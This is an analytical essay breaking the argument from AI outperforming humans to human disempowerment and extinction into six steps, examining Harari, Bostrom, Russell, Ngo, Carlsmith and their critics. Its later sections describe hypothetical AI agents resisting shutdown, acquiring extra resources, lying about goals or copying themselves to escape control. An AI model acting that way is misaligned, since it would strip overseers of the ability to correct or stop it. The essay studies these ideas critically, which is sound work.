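# From losing control of a human capability to extinction: the steps in the argument and where they are disputed

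## The argument in six steps

Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) hold that humans dominate the Earth because of one capability that no other species has. They argue that AI is overtaking humans in this capability, and that humanity may lose its future or its existence as a result. They disagree about whether the capability is language or general intelligence.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari gave the language version of the argument at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos in January 2026. He argued that humans took over the world because words let thousands and then millions of strangers cooperate. "This was our superpower," he said, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), and he argued that something has now emerged that will take it away. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the older, intelligence version in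 a 2014 book. Oxford Martin School's *Superintelligence* (2014) summarises his argument that cleverer brains gave humans their dominant position, that machines may one day be cleverer still, and that the fate of humans would then depend on the machines, much as the fate of gorillas now depends on humans.

Neither of these short statements gets as far as extinction. A gorilla whose fate depends on humans is still alive. Written out in full, the argument has six steps:

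1. Humans dominate the Earth because of a distinctive capability, an ability that sets them apart from other species and explains their dominance.
2. AI surpasses humans at that capability.
3. Whoever is best at the capability comes to control what it sustains, such as law, trade, armies and the supply of food.
4. Humans therefore undergo lasting disempowerment: they lose most of their ability to shape their own lives or the course of civilisation, and do not get it back.
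5. Lasting disempowerment is an existential catastrophe.
6. Humans die out.

The steps are different kinds of claims, so evidence for one may do little to support the next. Step 1, that humans rose through language or intelligence, is a claim about history. Step 2, that AI will surpass them at it, is a forecast about technology. Step 3 is a general principle about how skill turns into control, and the argument depends on it most, because without it the first two steps don't support the later ones. Even if step 3 is true, step 4 needs a further assumption. If AI systems gain control of trade, humans have lost control of it only if the two cannot share it, and *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) points out that more control for one party does not always mean less for another. Step 5 is a value judgement, and step 6 is a forecast about deaths.

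### Catastrophe and extinction

Disempowerment, in which people can no longer decide much that matters, could happen in at least two ways. In an AI takeover, AI systems seize power from humans. In gradual disempowerment, human influence shrinks as AI replaces people in the economy, culture and government, without anyone seizing power.

The standard definition of an existential catastrophe comes from Bostrom's work on existential risk, the risk of such a catastrophe. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, defines it as either the premature extinction of intelligent life that originated on Earth or the permanent and drastic destruction of that life's potential for desirable development. The philosopher Toby Ord's shorter definition, quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity*, is the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.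 Nobody has to die for either definition to apply. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, lists a world without humans, a world whose civilisation has collapsed beyond recovery, and a world whose civilisation is intact but permanently stuck in a terrible form.

In step 6, extinction means the death of every human being. Bostrom uses "human extinction" differently, because by "humanity" he means Earth-originating intelligent life. If people changed themselves so much that biologists would call them a new species, humanity in his sense would have survived.

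So steps 5 and 6 are separate conclusions, and a person can accept either one alone. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, describes an oppressive regime that uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the whole world, and most people who live afterwards live badly. The species survives, perhaps in large numbers, but its prospects are ruined. If AI systems took the regime's place, step 5 would be true and step 6 false. Bostrom's own classification allows for this outcome. Only one of his four classes of existential risk is extinction; the others are permanent stagnation, a future that reaches technological maturity in a hopelessly flawed form, and a good future that later goes to ruin.

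The reverse combination sounds stranger but has defenders. Greaves notes that replacing *Homo sapiens* with some other kind of being, AI included, need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, so long as the successors had the intelligence and sentience that made humans matter. Others doubt that an early end to humanity would be so bad, either because they give preventing suffering strong priority over creating happiness or because they think the harm humans do to other animals outweighs the good in human lives. Someone with any of these views could expect every human to die and still deny that this was an existential catastrophe. A person might also accept step 6 without step 5 for a more ordinary reason, believing that a comfortable but powerless humanity has lost little of value but is unlikely to last.

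Step 5 could be true even if AI had no reason to kill anybody, and extinction is not more likely just because powerlessness would be dreadful.

### Three ways to lose a capability

The word "lose" can mean several things. In the mildest sense, humans lose a capability when something else becomes better at it, even though they remain as good as they were. The neuroscientist Irene Tracey, who chaired the Davos session, had this sense in mind when she replied to Harari that cars already go faster than people and that people are comfortable with it.

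In another sense, people lose a capability when they stop exercising it and the skill fades. Chin and colleagues give the example of lighting a fire by rubbing sticks together, which few people can now do. They also describe three randomised trials by Liu and colleagues of what happens after people work with an AI assistant. In the trial on fraction problems, participants who had used the assistant solved 57% of the test problems once the researchers took it away without warning, against 73% for participants who had never had one. The trial measured what people do when help disappears, and the drop may or may not last.

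The most serious sense is that people can no longer bring about or steer the results that the capability used to secure for them. Fire shows how different these last two senses are. Someone who buys matches has given up the old skill but still decides when there will be a fire, and Chin and colleagues observe that matches made people better at lighting one. A tenant whose landlord controls the heating and forbids open flames might be excellent at lighting a fire with two sticks and still have no say in how warm the home is.

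An argument that starts with one of these senses and finishes with another is invalid, however true its parts sound. Suppose somebody reasons about calculators like this:

- Humans have lost arithmetic to calculators.
- A shopkeeper who loses arithmetic loses control of the shop's money.
- So shopkeepers have lost control of their money to calculators.

The conclusion is plainly false, but both premises seem right on a quick reading because each is true in a different sense of "lose". Humans have lost arithmetic in the sense that calculators are better at it and many people no longer do long multiplication by hand. But a shopkeeper loses control of the money only when there is no longer any way to get the sums done and act on them. If "lose" means being surpassed in both premises, the second is false, because a shopkeeper with a calculator still knows what is in the till. If it means no longer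 governing the results, the first is false. No single meaning makes both premises true, so the conclusion does not follow.

The same slip can occur in the six steps. Step 2 is about humans being surpassed, while step 4 is about humans no longer governing. A phrase such as "AI is taking our superpower" fits both, so a reader may move from one to the other without seeing any argument for the principle that connects them, which is that whoever is best at a capability comes to control what that capability sustains.

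This does not refute the argument. A defender can answer that calculators are a poor comparison because AI agents, unlike calculators, can order stock, set prices and decide which sums to do. Harari makes a similar point when he insists that AI is an agent and not a tool. The argument needs a reason for step 3, and this is one that has to be judged on its merits.

### Control over AI and control over what people care about

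"Loss of control" is also ambiguous. Most of the literature on AI safety uses the phrase to mean losing control of the AI system itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) applies it to scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Other writers use it more broadly. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting such events, quotes a policy practitioner who finds the term "poorly defined to date", and notes that a chatbot that gets round one of its guardrails is technically a case of it. It also describes a scale from Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. The scale runs from deviations that do limited harm, through severe damage that people can still contain, to losses that are permanent and as severe as possible.

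All of this is about controlling the machine. Chin and colleagues complain that researchers and governments discuss the loss of control at length without first saying what control is. They define it as the ability to "set and get goals". More exactly, it is the ability to set goals that one could plausibly attain and then achieve them reliably, where the goals are not a foregone conclusion. This rules out control of the sunrise, which happens whatever anyone does, and of an honest lottery, which one can win but not reliably. A farmer who has a great harvest but cannot cook still goes hungry, and so lacks control over what mattered, having dinner.

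According to Chin and colleagues, being in control in this sense requires four things. A person or group must be able to set goals and change them when circumstances change. It needs a working loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and doing it. It needs enough capacity to cope with whatever gets in the way. The people, institutions and machines it relies on must have goals that fit well enough with its own.

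On this account, the object of control is whatever people care about, such as a reliable supply of food, and control over AI is at most a means to it. People might keep the food coming even if nobody controlled some AI system, provided that the system did not disrupt farms, transport or shops. Chin and colleagues say explicitly that humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without direct control over AI. They write that many authors imply that losing control of AI leads to losing control of these things, but that it is not always clear how this would happen concretely. A defender of the six steps who relies on examples of AI systems evading oversight therefore still has to explain how this would lead people to lose control of what they care about.

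They also argue that humans can lose control of what they care about without AI gaining it. AI only has to disrupt the conditions that human control depends on. One way is to produce more disturbances than an institution can handle. Fake evidence takes far less effort to make with AI than to check, so a court that receives enough of it may no longer be able to reach sound verdicts reliably, even though no AI system has any say over them. Another way is to weaken an institution's ability to respond. After introducing an AI assistant, the payments company Klarna slowed its hiring and shrank its customer-service workforce. It then found that service had suffered, especially in unusual cases, and went back to hiring people.

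The same could happen to food. If wholesalers, hauliers and supermarkets all left their ordering to a few similar AI models and let their experienced planners go, one shared fault might empty the shelves in many places at once, with nobody left who could do the work by hand. This case is hypothetical, but the supply of AI models is already concentrated. Chin and colleagues cite an estimate that three companies supplied 88% of the business market for access to large language models in late 2025, and they warn that failures at so few suppliers could affect many customers at once. In the hypothetical case, the businesses would have lost control of the food supply, but AI would not have taken it from them in any useful sense, because it was never trying to direct the food anywhere.

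This weakens the idea that control must pass to whoever is most capable, since control can disappear. But it also means the argument can reach step 4 without step 3. A sceptic who shows that AI will never seize or inherit control of the economy would still need to show that humans will keep it.

The definition's drawback is its breadth. If control is the ability to set and get goals, people lose some of it whenever they miss a train, and governments whenever they lose an election. Chin and colleagues accept this and conclude that one must always ask who has lost control, and at what level. Their best example is the *Titanic*. If only four compartments had flooded, the crew would have lost control of part of the ship but probably still have reached New York. The iceberg opened five, and the ship sank. Step 4 concerns a loss like the sinking, which affects humanity as a whole, extends to its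 most basic goals and cannot be put right. A chatbot's mistake or a bad week at a supermarket is evidence of such a loss only if there is some reason to expect the damage to spread to higher levels.

Even if humans permanently lost control of AI, the last two steps would not necessarily follow. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) accepts that scenarios where nobody can regain control will not always lead to extinction or catastrophe, but predicts that they will still fall short of an ideal future. The outcomes it considers extend to the complete marginalisation of humanity. Step 5 concerns whether marginalisation without deaths is itself a catastrophe.

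### Where people divide

People dispute the argument at four points. The first is whether being surpassed at a capability means losing control of what depends on it. The second is whether powerful AI must mean powerless humans, since AI systems might gain great power over people while people kept, or even increased, their power to achieve things for themselves. The third, disputed among those who expect lasting powerlessness, is whether it would be an existential catastrophe if everyone survived it. The fourth is whether a powerless humanity would eventually die out.

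## Harari's argument from language

Harari made the argument from language several years before Davos, most fully in a 2023 essay for The Economist. *AI has hacked the operating system of human civilization* starts from the claim that language is "the stuff almost all human culture is made of". He argues that people created human rights by telling stories and writing laws, rather than inheriting them through DNA, and that gods came from myths and scriptures. Money depends on stories too, because more than 90% of it is only digital information and gets its value from what bankers, finance ministers and cryptocurrency promoters tell people about it. His examples include the fraudsters Sam Bankman-Fried and Bernie Madoff, who were extremely good at telling stories despite being bad at creating real value.

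If a law, a god or a currency exists because people believe what they hear and read about it, then whoever produces the most convincing words can change it. Until now, only humans have had this power. The printing press and the radio spread people's ideas, whereas AI can produce new ones. Harari expects AI to imitate the human texts it learned from at first, then move further away from them each year, until people live in a culture whose stories, laws and religions come from something that isn't human. He calls this the end of the "human-dominated part" of history.

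Harari's argument does not require AI to be conscious or to control robots. The worry is that people will willingly do what AI suggests, so the argument applies even to a language model that can't hold a gun. A false picture of the world is harder to resist than a visible army, because those who believe it see nothing wrong. Harari compares this to Plato's cave, whose prisoners take shadows on a wall for reality. In another essay from 2023, quoted by Stuff (2023), he writes that AI is seizing "the master key to civilization".

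But the Economist essay offers thin evidence that machines can move people like this. Its main example is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who said publicly in 2022 that the company's chatbot LaMDA had become sentient, and lost his job over it. Harari thinks Lemoine was probably wrong, but asks what else AI could induce people to do if it could lead someone to risk a well-paid job. The case shows a chatbot changing what an intelligent person believed and did, but the chatbot did not persuade Google, which had the power to dismiss him.

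### An agent and not a tool

At Davos, Harari put more weight on a different reason for thinking AI is unlike the printing press. A knife can cut salad or kill someone, and a person decides which. He argued that AI is a knife that decides by itself and that it can also invent new kinds of knives, music, medicine and money.

Harari illustrated the danger with a partly legendary story about how the Anglo-Saxons came to rule Britain. According to the automatic transcript of the session, he said the Britons were fighting the Picts and the Scots, who came from the north, and were not fighting very well. Their king, Vortigern, had heard that people in Germany and Scandinavia were good fighters, so he brought some over as mercenaries. The Anglo-Saxons defeated the Picts and the Scots, then noticed that the country was rich and its people weak and disunited, and took it. Harari complained that leaders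 understand that human mercenaries have minds of their own and may rebel, but plan to let AI fight their wars without considering that AI could take power from them.

The story gives a reason, missing from the 2023 essay, why skill might turn into control. But skill is only part of that reason. The mercenaries were better fighters than the Britons from the start, and for a while they did the job they were hired to do. They took over because they also wanted the country for themselves, were already inside it with weapons, and faced people who could not unite against them. If they had not wanted the country, the Britons would have had a good hired army.

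So the story is a warning about misaligned AI systems, meaning ones whose goals or behaviour conflict with what people want from them. Harari said little at Davos to show that AI will be misaligned. He argued that anything that wants to survive learns to lie and manipulate, and that the last four years have shown that AI agents can acquire the will to survive. He did not say which experiments he had in mind.

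Some critics object to calling AI an agent at all. Dialektika's *The Philosophical Misdiagnosis of AI by Yuval Noah Harari* responds that the Economist essay confuses the tool with the people who use it. It argues that ChatGPT writes a poem or a news report only when somebody asks for one, so the real issue is the human decisions behind AI's development, deployment and regulation. That description of ChatGPT is now outdated, since an AI agent can work through a long task after a single instruction and choose its own steps. The argument about human decisions is stronger, because an agent still gets into a bank's systems or a court's files because somebody lets it in.

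Harari himself now calls it irresponsible to say that an AI takeover is inevitable. He said so in an August 2026 interview with The Economist, part of which InoSMI's *ИИ нас победит* (2026) carries in Russian. He also mocked Elon Musk for talking as if the richest man in the world, at the head of a giant AI company, could do nothing about it.

### Is law made of words?

The central claim of Harari's Davos speech is that "anything made of words will be taken over by AI". He said that if laws are made of words, AI will take over the legal system; if books are just combinations of words, AI will take over books; and if religion is built from words, AI will take over religion. Much of the argument depends on whether these conditions are true and on what "made of" means.

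A court needs a written order to evict someone, but the order works because a judge with the authority to make it has signed it, bailiffs will come if the tenant ignores it, and most people accept that courts may settle such matters. If a passer-by wrote a perfect eviction order, nobody would have to move out. AI may well be able to write a better order than the judge can, with more precedents and fewer mistakes, but that would not give it the court's authority, means of enforcement or public consent. Law clerks often draft opinions for judges, and some of them surely write better than the judge does, but this doesn't give them the judge's authority.

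In *HARARI’S 2030s*, the philosopher Slavoj Žižek (2026) agrees with Harari's premise that language is ceasing to be a tool that humans use and is starting to work as an agent of its own. This may be right for poems and rumours, but courts are different, because a sentence is a judgment only when a judge pronounces it.

Money fails the test on Harari's own description. In the August interview, according to Hindustan Times' *Yuval Noah Harari on the economic and political perils of AI*, he called it a "very creative, imaginative way to build trust between strangers". People give up goods for money because they trust that others will accept it in turn. Words help to build that trust, but a baker who doubts that others will accept a new currency will not sell bread for it, however well someone describes it.

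Harari's argument is strongest when applied to religion. He said at Davos that Judaism grants ultimate authority to words in books, and that people have authority in it only because they learn those words. No human can remember all the words in all the Jewish books, but AI easily can. If authority depended only on learning, it would soon belong to a machine. But a congregation chooses its rabbi and can reject even the most learned candidate.

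Harari's reply is that authority, enforcement and consent also depend on words. At Davos he said that engineers make weapons and soldiers use them, but to build an army somebody has to use ideology or religion to convince thousands of strangers to cooperate. The bailiff comes to the door because of a contract and a belief in the law. If AI could rewrite such beliefs, it would not need the judge's signature. This reply supports the inference, but it makes step 3 a claim about persuasion. Besides writing well, AI would have to get very large numbers of people to abandon their existing loyalties while governments, churches and companies, many with AI of their own, tried to preserve those loyalties. Experiments on AI persuasion offer some evidence of how hard that would be.

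AI could also gain influence over institutions without persuading anybody of anything new, if the people in charge kept their authority but stopped using their own judgement. A judge with too many cases might sign whatever AI drafted because the drafts were usually right. Harari described something like this in finance to The Economist. He said that few people understand the bond market even now, and that AI can handle such things easily, so people will hand it more and more financial decisions. He said AI will then build instruments far more complex than stocks and bonds, until no human can tell a president or prime minister why the market has crashed.

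Harari thinks trust is already moving in this direction. His examples are people who distrust bankers but trust the algorithms that run cryptocurrencies, and people who distrust editors but get their news from a feed that an algorithm arranges. The first example is weaker than he suggests. He calls cryptocurrencies "AI money", but Bitcoin runs on fixed rules that humans wrote and makes no decisions. The example still shows that people will rely on a system most of them don't understand.

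Harari closed the Davos speech by asking the leaders in the room whether their countries would recognise AI systems as legal persons and, if not, how they meant to stop it. This question fits the picture of handing things over better than it fits the slogan about words, because legislatures and courts grant legal personhood, and an AI system can't acquire it just by writing well. Harari's answer is that AI systems can act as persons before the law recognises them, as bots have done on social media for at least a decade. He warned that in ten years somebody else would have decided whether AI systems may act as persons in markets, courts and churches.

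### Feelings and financial advice

Harari thinks people are more than words. If thinking means putting words in order, he said at Davos, then AI already thinks better than many humans. He answered those who call it glorified autocomplete by asking whether they know where their own next word comes from, but critics such as the linguist Emily Bender reject the comparison. People also notice pain, fear or love when they watch themselves think, and there is so far no evidence that AI feels anything, even if it can describe love better than any poet. Harari argued that whether humans keep a place in the world will depend on the value they give to such feelings and to wisdom that nobody can put into words. The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026) records that in London in October 2026 he put the question "what am I beyond the words?" to everyone who wants to stay free.

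This allowance weakens his own inference. He also said at Davos that every legal system contains a tension between the letter of the law and its spirit, and a legal system with a spirit is not made only of words. Even so, feelings may make a life worth living, but they do not give people the power to protect themselves. Cows presumably feel pain and fear too, and they have no say in how farmers treat them.

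On stage, Tracey first doubted that words separate humans from other animals as neatly as Harari supposed. She then objected that people would care less about a robot that outran Usain Bolt over 100 metres than about Bolt himself. People know that animals and machines can beat athletes, but they still enjoy the Olympics because they value the training and the struggle. She thought the same attitude might extend to thinking and writing, and told Harari that she would value his book more than one generated by AI.

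Harari asked whether she would do so even if the AI had better ideas than he did. He then changed the example to investing money. A human consultant has a life story that you can empathise with, while an AI consultant has neither a life story nor emotions but gives better advice. "Which one will you follow?" he asked.

Each of them chose an example that suited their argument. People watch a race for the runners but invest for the returns. Much of what keeps a society going, such as banking, medicine and transport, is more like investing than sport, so Tracey's point may hold for novelists and sprinters without showing that people would keep their influence over the economy. Courts fall in between, because a defendant wants the right verdict but may also want a human to answer for it.

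Yet Harari's example does not show a loss of control either. A client who takes the better advice has decided what the money is for, can compare the results with those of other advisers, and can leave. Such a client may well have more control over their life than one who hired the sympathetic human. The arrangement goes wrong if the adviser has aims of its own, or if the client can no longer tell good advice from bad. At Davos, Harari turned next to the first danger, with the story of the mercenaries. The second was the main theme of his interviews later that year.

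### What Harari expects to happen

Harari's conclusion has changed since 2023, though less than the headlines about it. The Economist essay warned that AI threatened "the survival of human civilization", but already made clear that this need not mean deaths. Harari wrote that nuclear weapons could physically destroy civilisation, whereas AI could "annihilate our mental and social world". In July 2023, at a United Nations summit on AI in Geneva, he again left extinction aside, as Fortune (2023) noted. He predicted that if people could no longer tell humans from bots, trust would collapse and free societies with it, although dictatorships might survive.

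The word "extinction" appears two months later, in a report on Harari's talk at the CogX Festival in London. Taylor (2023), in *‘Sapiens’ author says AI is an alien threat*, wrote that Harari saw AI as an alien species that could trigger humanity's extinction. But the word is Taylor's, and Harari doesn't use it in any of the remarks the article quotes. He spoke of the end of the period in which humans dominate. He also spoke of aliens who might be nice and cure cancer but would "take our power to control the world", a scenario in which humans lose control but survive.

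Harari also said, "Maybe we don't survive it this time," when discussing how badly humans handle new technology. In his account, after the Industrial Revolution it took people a century or more of failed experiments, including imperialism, communism and Nazism, to get it somewhat right. He feared that another round would destroy hundreds of millions of lives even if humanity survived. In this argument, people die because societies make terrible mistakes while they adapt, which could happen whether or not AI was better than humans at language.

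Harari again warned of a loss of dominance in October 2023, when he told the International Astronautical Congress in Baku that the era of human domination of the planet might soon end, as Simpson (2023) reports. In *How to safeguard your mind in the age of junk information*, he says that AI might "enslave or destroy us", but he doesn't explain how it would destroy us and moves on at once to what it would be like to live surrounded by culture made by AI.

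By the autumn of 2026, Harari's biggest fear was that people would gradually lose their understanding of the world and control over their lives, as people with dementia do. He told Czech Television, Business Today reports, that he feared this "collective dementia of humankind" more than robots shooting people in the street. He argued that humans took over the planet by building bureaucracies such as banks, courts and governments, and that AI is far better suited to these than humans, who evolved in forests. Cows know that humans exist but have no idea of money, although financial markets determine much of what happens to them. "We are the cows of the future," he said. He expected this to happen in 10 or 20 years, and said nobody knows how people would then buy bread.

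Harari's comparison conflates not understanding a system with having no control over it. Most people today do not understand the bond market, but they don't live like cattle, partly because other people do understand it and partly because they can vote, sue and move their savings. A financial system that no human understood would be new, and it would leave people without experts to rely on, but that alone would not take away their votes or their courts. Governments already steer national economies that nobody fully understands, though often badly, and they can tell whether prices are rising and whether people have work. Harari needs a further reason to think that humans could not judge the new system by its results, or could not change it if they disliked those results.

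Harari returned to the theme in a conversation with Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division. The Humanist Review published it in *On the Eve of Abundance* (2026) on 18 November. Harari said humans could use AI to destroy themselves mentally, and contrasted this with the physical destruction nuclear weapons cause, much as he had in 2023. Suleyman was more hopeful, pointing to humanity's record of adapting and to likely advances in medicine and materials. Harari accepted these points, but asked who would control the resulting abundance and decide how to share it.

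Harari plainly asserts the first two of the six steps, but he is inconsistent about which capability is distinctive. He told Czech Television that humans' dominance did not come from individuals being cleverer than other animals. According to The Nerve, he argued in London the same month that a less intelligent entity has never controlled a more intelligent one, using chickens and humans as the example. If people rule chickens because people have institutions, the example is weak evidence of what intelligence does on its own.

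Step 3 sounds like a universal law in Harari's Davos speech, but he has since softened it. According to InternetUA's *Харарі оцінив шанси людства зберегти контроль над ШІ* (2026), he told The Economist that the outcome depends on whether humanity allows AI's intellectual lead to become political and social control. On that view, AI can surpass people without people losing control. Step 4 then becomes a conditional forecast that AI will take over within about ten years if the present race continues, though as of 2026 humans can still prevent it. Harari offers little argument that the loss of control would be permanent, apart from the comparisons with farm animals. He clearly thinks it would be a disaster, but he does not try to show that it would destroy most of humanity's long-term potential, as step 5 requires. Step 6 is not part of the argument from language.

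## The argument that a more capable species takes control

In Harari's story, the Anglo-Saxon mercenaries took Britain because they wanted it for themselves, but he gave little reason to think AI systems would want anything similar. The older argument, from intelligence, is meant to provide a reason. According to this argument, a capable enough AI system would have reason to seek power over people whatever goal its makers had given it, and this would lead to an AI takeover.

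### Gorillas, chimpanzees and mice

The computer scientist Stuart Russell named Bostrom's comparison with gorillas "the gorilla problem". In his book *Human Compatible*, quoted in Transpolitica's *The Control Problem*, he adds that the ancestors of modern gorillas accidentally created the lineage leading to humans about ten million years ago. On this comparison, AI companies are now deliberately creating a line of machines more capable than humans.

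Russell (2022) argues in *If We Succeed* that if humans owe their power to their intelligence and then build machines more intelligent than themselves, they will have to keep power forever over machines more powerful than they are. He quotes a 1951 lecture in which Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, said that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control at some stage.

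The comparison doesn't require intelligence to be a single quantity. The writer Kevin Kelly has objected that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), Russell answers that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memories than humans but still survive only because humans let them. AI could likewise remain worse than people at some things but be better at those that matter for control.

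Carlsmith's report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), calls the comparison "suggestive, but far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never decided the fate of mice. An uneducated human living alone would probably do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments, so culture and technology may explain human dominance better than individual brains do. Most importantly, in Carlsmith's view, chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas humans can shape the AI systems they build.

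In a later essay, Carlsmith reduces the argument to one premise, that AI would be like a second advanced species more powerful than humans, and the conclusion "That's scary." He likes it as an appeal to intuition, but notes that with AI "we get to build the aliens". According to the Oxford Martin School's page on Bostrom's book, Bostrom saw the same difference, that humans have one advantage the gorillas lacked because they make the first move.

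The strongest counterexample to step 3 is that chimpanzees are cleverer than mice but don't control their lives. Crows are also cleverer than pigeons and don't control them. Only humans have come to control other species on such a large scale, so it is possible, but a lead in intelligence doesn't usually produce that control.

### What has to be true besides capability

In *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo tried to set out what else the argument needs. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with the broad abilities of a human mind. Ngo calls his version the "second species" argument, and it has four premises. First, people will build AI systems that are much better than humans at using general cognitive skills to understand the world. Second, these systems will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale, long-term goals. Third, their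 goals will be misaligned by default, because what people want is complicated and the tools for shaping an AI system's goals are inadequate. Fourth, such systems would gain control of humanity's future through better intelligence, technology and coordination.

Only the first of these is about how capable AI will be. Ngo was most confident in it, then in the last, then in the one about misalignment, and least confident that AI systems would have large, long-term goals. He conceded that his reasoning about goals might rely too much on treating machines like people. But he thought the question of motives could not be avoided, because humans came to dominate through both intelligence and what he calls a "relentless drive to survive and thrive". An equally intelligent species without that drive might have achieved little.

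Carlsmith divides the argument more finely, and gives it a deadline of 2070 so that many readers will live to see whether it is right. He assigns each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. In plainer words than his, they are:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, and that make plans with a good understanding of what power would do for them.
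2. People will have strong incentives to build and use such systems.
3. It will be much harder to build ones that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do so but still look attractive to use.
4. Some of the systems in use will seek power in unintended ways and do enormous damage, say more than a trillion dollars' worth.
5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered.
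6. That disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe.

The first premise requires agency as well as greater capability than humans. Carlsmith has in mind the kind of thinking a person does when planning a trip from New York to San Francisco and then taking it. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world champion at Go, plans in this way, but its model of the world covers only the board, so it could not work out that more computing power would help it win. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request also lacks the required agency, unless it chose the plan to advance some objective of its own. Either system could be far better than any human at its task without posing this kind of threat.

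The argument depends on incentives because nobody has to build agents. Carlsmith lists several reasons why an automated economy might do without them. For example, translating a text or classifying a protein does not seem to require one. He expects people to build them anyway, mainly because they are useful, since running a company or a scientific experiment means choosing actions for their results. He also expects some to arise as a side effect. If people want tables and the cheapest wood is flammable, he says, then people have an incentive to make flammable tables, even though no customer asked for flammability. In 2021 he thought existing AI systems lacked either planning or this wider awareness. Companies now sell agents that carry out long tasks by themselves, so this premise looks considerably more plausible than it did then.

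The premise about alignment is that safe agents, even if possible, are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look good enough. The dangerous ones are misaligned, meaning that they competently pursue something their designers did not want. An AI system that tries to make money on the stock market and picks the wrong shares is incompetent, not misaligned. Carlsmith compares a misaligned system to an employee who steals, and an incompetent one to an employee who gives a bad presentation. If the premise is true, a company in a hurry may use a dangerous agent without knowing it.

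A misaligned AI system does not necessarily seek power, so the argument treats power-seeking as a separate premise. Carlsmith imagines an AI system that runs an electricity grid. Because of a fault in its objectives, it sends electricity only to town A during certain storms, when it should also supply town B. People in town B might die, but the system does not try to acquire more computers or stop engineers from replacing it. The harm is therefore limited to what the system can do with the power it already has, and people can correct the fault. Carlsmith finds it much harder to see how a fault like that could threaten all of humanity.

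An AI system that seeks power may still not gain much of it. The argument that it would succeed on a large scale is that a capable agent would work against the people trying to stop it, perhaps by copying itself, lying about its goals or making people depend on it. Carlsmith contrasts this with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. According to Ngo, whether the agent would win depends on how fast AI develops, how well people can see what AI systems are doing, how tightly they restrict those systems, and how well people cooperate with one another. Carlsmith also expects such agents to share the world with many other AI systems, some of which may help to contain them.

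The last premise matches step 5. Carlsmith is concerned there with AI systems disempowering people who have lost control of them, and he does not assume that humans should always keep power.

Together these premises replace step 3, the law that the most capable party always ends up in control, with a series of claims about what companies will build, what those systems will do and whether anyone can stop them. This makes the argument much better, but it also gives critics more claims to dispute. Most of the philosophical criticism has been about the connection between having a goal and seeking power.

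### Why power helps with almost any goal

Carlsmith expects misaligned agents to seek power because of instrumental convergence, the idea that certain means are useful for almost any goal, so agents with very different goals will tend to pursue the same means. Bostrom, who developed the idea from earlier work by Steve Omohundro, lists five such means: staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and acquiring resources.

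Suppose a library gives an AI agent a single goal, to catalogue as many old letters as possible this year. With one computer, it can catalogue a million. The librarians plan to switch it off at the end of June, which would leave the total at 500,000. If the agent prevents this, it reaches a million, and if it also gets a second computer in January, it reaches two million. An agent that cares only about the total will prefer staying on to being switched off, and will prefer having the second computer as well, even if it doesn't value survival or computers for their own sake. The same would be true if its goal were to sort parcels or check proofs, because staying on and having a second computer would also let it do more of that work.

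Russell uses this reasoning against people who say that AI will have no instinct for self-preservation unless somebody builds one in. He argues that nobody has to build one in, because an agent that is switched off can't achieve whatever objective it has. He makes the same reply to those who think people could always turn off a dangerous machine, arguing that a superintelligent one would have thought of that and taken steps to prevent it.

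Carlsmith presents an OpenAI experiment as an early case of AI agents discovering that resources are useful. OpenAI trained two teams of simple AI agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable blocks and ramps. It rewarded the hiders for staying out of sight and the seekers for seeing them, but gave neither team any reward for touching the objects. The hiders still learned to barricade themselves in with blocks, and later to take the ramps before the seekers could use them to get in. Carlsmith also notes that the trainers had done nothing to discourage this, whereas companies will presumably train their AI systems hard against seizing things.

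The library example depends on the agent having a crude goal. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. Stopping to acquire advanced technology or hoard resources would be irrational for this agent because it would delay the milk. The library's agent would also behave differently if its goal included respecting the librarians' decisions.

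Russell wants to build machines that are unsure what people want. *If We Succeed* reports that such a machine can have a reason to let people switch it off. Suppose an AI system estimates that a plan has a 60% chance of doing people 10 units of good and a 40% chance of doing them 10 units of harm. If it goes ahead without asking, it does 2 units of good on average (6 minus 4). If it first lets people switch it off, and they do so whenever the plan is harmful, the average rises to 6 because the harm never happens. A machine that aims for what people want therefore does better by letting them switch it off.

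That gain depends on the machine's uncertainty and on people's judgement. If the system is certain that the plan is good, asking adds nothing, and if people press the switch at random, asking halves the expected benefit to 1. So some designs remove the incentive to resist, at least in theory, and the argument for takeover needs a reason why companies won't manage to build something like them. Carlsmith's third premise is meant to provide that reason, since instrumental convergence alone does not.

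### From useful power to total power

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (June 2026), the philosopher David Thorstad accepts that power is useful but argues that the case for takeover conflates three claims of very different strength. The weakest is that power would make an agent more likely to achieve any of a wide range of goals. The second is that a wide range of agents will actually pursue power. The strongest is that they will pursue so much power that, if they succeeded, humanity would be permanently disempowered. Only the strongest claim leads to catastrophe, and Thorstad argues that the usual arguments do not establish it.

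Thorstad writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An agent can have several goals and refuse to sacrifice all the others to one of them. Gallow similarly writes that being a billionaire would help him, but he isn't trying to become one, since he values the time it would take more than the money.

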